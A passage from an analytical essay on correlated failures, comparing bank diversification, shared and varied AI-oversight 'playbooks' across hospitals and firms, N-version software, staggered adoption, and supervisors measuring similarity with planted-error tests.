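If each bank puts everything into a different asset, it fails whenever its asset falls, which happens 10% of the time. Both banks fail 1% of the time. If each bank instead puts half its money into each asset, it survives a 40% fall in one of them, because it loses only 20% overall. It fails if either asset loses 80% or if both lose 40%, which happens 4.6% of the time. But the banks now always fail together, so both also fail 4.6% of the time.

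| | One bank's chance of failing | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds a different asset | 10% | 1% |
| Each bank holds half of each asset | 4.6% | 4.6% |

Each bank prefers to diversify because this more than halves its own risk. With these numbers, diversification is worse for the economy only if two banks failing together do more than five times as much damage as one. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, a double failure does four times as much damage, so the economy is still slightly better off if both banks diversify.

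Beale and colleagues suggested that regulators could encourage banks to diversify differently from one another. Their evidence comes from simulated banks, so it shows the conflict is possible but not how serious it is in practice.

The same conflict could arise with AI vendors. A hospital that divides its work equally among four vendors loses only a quarter of its AI services when one vendor goes down. If it can cope with that loss, it is safer than a hospital with one vendor. But if losing a quarter is enough to close the emergency department, and every hospital in the region divides its work equally among the same four vendors, an outage at any one of them closes every emergency department in the region.

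Checks are different because an error does harm only if it gets past all of them. A hospital that adds the medicine-comparing program to its nurse's review reduces both its own risk and the risk of a mass failure, even if every other hospital adds the same program. Hedden and Raghavan see this advantage in combining algorithms.

### Four playbooks for 100 firms

In the example with the rare, severe trigger, 100 firms share one playbook and an average of two fail per period. In 1% of periods, the trigger exposes the gap in the playbook and about half the firms fail.

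In a more varied case, the firms are split equally among four playbooks, each with a different gap. Each gap has its own trigger, which also arrives in 1% of periods, independently of the others. Every firm is as likely to fail as before, so the average number of failures is still two.

In each group of 25 firms that share a playbook, the number of failures has a variance of about 1.9. The four groups are independent, so their variances add up to about 7.5, compared with 25 when all the firms share one playbook. If harm equals the square of the number of failures, average harm is the variance plus the square of the average number of failures, so it falls from 29 to about 11.5.

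| 100 firms | Average failures | Ten or more fail | Thirty or more fail | Average squared failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One playbook | 2 | once in 100 periods | once in 100 | 29 |
| Two playbooks | 2 | once in 50 | once in 320 | 17.4 |
| Four playbooks | 2 | once in 27 | once in 11,000 | 11.5 |
| A different playbook at every firm | 2 | once in 29,000 | practically never | 6 |

Clusters of ten or more failures are nearly four times as common with four playbooks as with one, because there are four gaps to trigger. But such a cluster usually involves about 14 firms instead of 50, so very large clusters would be far rarer.

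Most of the benefit comes from the first few playbooks. Going from one playbook to two achieves half of the possible reduction in harm, and going to four achieves three quarters. However, firms have to be spread fairly evenly across them. If 70 firms use the most popular playbook and ten use each of the others, average harm is about 18, slightly higher than with two equally popular playbooks.

The benefit also depends on how quickly harm grows with the number of failures. If harm is proportional to that number, it averages two units in every row and variety doesn't reduce it. If harm grows as the number of failures to the power of 1.5, four playbooks reduce it by about a quarter, from 5.9 to 4.3, rather than by 60%. The loss estimates for the CrowdStrike outage aren't enough to determine which assumption is closest to the truth, so the figure of 11.5 is only an illustration.

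Eckhardt and Lee's argument is a reason to expect a smaller benefit, because people who write separate playbooks will overlook some of the same things. If half of the triggers that affect each playbook hit a gap that all four share, average squared harm is about 20, and the field loses roughly half the gain it would have had from four entirely separate gaps.

### How much worse can the playbooks be?

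The strongest objection to variety is that some playbooks will be worse than the one they replace. In the example with separate gaps, each of the four playbooks could be about 1.9 times as failure-prone before average squared harm returned to 29, assuming that triggers and ordinary failures rise by the same factor. The field would then average nearly four failures per period instead of two.

If every firm wrote its own playbook, the firms could be about 2.5 times as failure-prone before the advantage of variety disappeared. That is not much more room for error than with four playbooks, considering how much weaker a home-made playbook could be. A rural hospital with 35 sepsis cases a year, for example, can hardly design and test a good control by itself. A few competent playbooks therefore seem much better than a hundred home-made ones.

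Firms have little reason to switch to a less popular playbook that is even slightly worse. A firm that does so fails more often, while everyone else gets most of the benefit of the added variety. Its managers would also find the choice harder to defend after an accident, as Meyer and Rowan would expect.

More playbooks also cost more to write. Littlewood and colleagues point out that each version of a program repeats the whole cost of coding, though engineers can save some testing by comparing versions with each other. They ask whether the same money would achieve more if spent on a single version. It may not, because testing has diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, and the rest are hard to find. In one large set of problem reports on IBM systems, the rarest faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years and made up a third of all the faults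 found. A field that has already tested its main playbook thoroughly might learn more from funding a second one.

### Slower fixes and harder audits

Splitting firms among several playbooks would also slow the discovery of gaps. In the earlier example, a supplier with 50 clients would see the first failure from a gap after about two and a half months on average. If four suppliers split those clients, each would take about eight and a half months on average to discover a gap in its own playbook.

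Suppliers could avoid most of this delay by warning each other. But sharing warnings makes their playbooks more alike, particularly if they share the exact repair too. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the same trade-off in software, where testing makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. This loss of variety is usually fine, since a gap that everyone has closed can't cause a mass failure. It becomes a problem if everyone adopts the same faulty repair.

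Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether the benefits of isolating teams outweigh the drawbacks. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between software engineers and systems engineers, who help each other catch mistakes in the requirements that could affect every version. Hospitals would face a similar problem if they stopped discussing AI incidents to keep their methods independent.

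Variety also makes auditing harder. An examiner who knows one playbook well can quickly spot a missing control, but with four playbooks the examiner has to learn all four. Supervisors could ask every firm to report the same figures, but firms may then rearrange their work to produce them. Something similar happened in the N-version experiment with the 64-page specification, where the need to compare intermediate results limited how differently the programmers could work.

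### A common minimum with variation above it

CHAI's baseline controls come close to a common minimum for hospitals. Such a minimum would deal with the worst home-made controls while leaving some variety. But hospitals that stop at the minimum will still end up with similar controls.

A minimum standard can also link firms' risks more closely. In the model in *Why the micro-prudential regulation fails* (Zhou, 2010), a capital requirement leads each financial institution to take less risk but makes the system more closely linked. This is a theoretical result about capital, so it doesn't show that minimum standards for AI would have the same effect. But it does mean a supervisor can't judge such a standard only by whether individual firms become safer.

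The dispute about N-version programming suggests how to write a minimum standard. Avizienis wanted a specification to state completely what a program must do but leave programmers the widest possible choice of how to do it. A standard could likewise require hospitals to catch omitted medicines without specifying whether a pharmacist, a nurse or a program does it. Small hospitals would still need a ready-made method, but they could choose from several.

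### Staggered adoption and different monitoring

CrowdStrike now releases its files in stages, and firms could adopt a new playbook the same way. Staggering adoption lets every firm eventually use the best playbook. It works well if a fault shows up soon after adoption.

Staggering adoption does little to protect against rare triggers. Suppose 100 firms adopt a playbook in four groups, three months apart, and the event that would expose a gap in it has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The chance of that event during the nine-month rollout is less than 1%, so all 100 firms would almost certainly have the gap before anyone discovered it.

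Firms could also share most of a playbook but monitor their AI differently. Gradient Institute recommends combining different kinds of checks within one system, and Littlewood and Miller provide a theoretical reason to spread methods across a group. They considered systems that need only one working version. If five versions have to come from three methods and everything else is equal, using two methods twice and the third once is better than using one method three times and the others once each.

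This theorem doesn't apply to every arrangement. Littlewood and colleagues note that in a majority vote, different methods can do worse than a single method, even if all the methods are equally reliable on average. Forty hospitals with different monitoring methods also don't back each other up. When one hospital's method catches a new kind of error, the others benefit only if they hear about it in time. Different monitoring should therefore be most useful together with a reporting network such as ECRI's.

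There is no direct evidence yet of how much varying monitoring across firms would reduce mass failures of AI. The software experiments support the general idea, but programs that answer the same input are much easier to compare than hospitals with different patients and staff.

### Supervisors who measure similarity

Beale and colleagues' proposal requires supervisors to know how similar firms are to one another. Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, and Robert May similarly argued in *Systemic Risk in Banking Ecosystems* (2011) that regulators should give much more weight to diversity across the financial system. For AI oversight, counting vendors would be easy but would miss the similarity between firms that use different vendors but the same checks. Comparing firms' written policies would not show whether they follow them.

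A better measure would come from giving many firms the same test. A supervisor could send forty hospitals the same twenty letters, each with one planted error, to put through their normal checks. The share of hospitals that miss an error is an estimate of Eckhardt and Lee's *θ*(*x*) for that error. Littlewood and colleagues thought that software developers could rarely estimate it because they would need many independently written versions of one program, but a supervisor of forty hospitals already has forty sets of checks to compare.

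The average result would not show how often hospitals miss the same errors. Suppose each of the 20 errors gets past 8 of the 40 hospitals in one region, while in another region 4 errors get past all 40 hospitals and the other 16 get past none. Hospitals in both regions miss 20% of the errors on average, but two randomly chosen hospitals both miss the same error about 4% of the time in the first region and 20% of the time in the second. The second region's supervisor would know which four gaps to close, and could close them without making the hospitals use different playbooks.

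Knight and Leveson reached a similar conclusion about software. They noted that hardware designers look for ways their components could fail together and change the design to avoid them, rather than relying on chance to make the components fail differently. Measuring similarity would help supervisors do the same for AI oversight, though only for errors that someone has thought to plant. Supervisors would also have to keep changing the letters, because a consultancy that got hold of them could teach all forty hospitals to pass the test.
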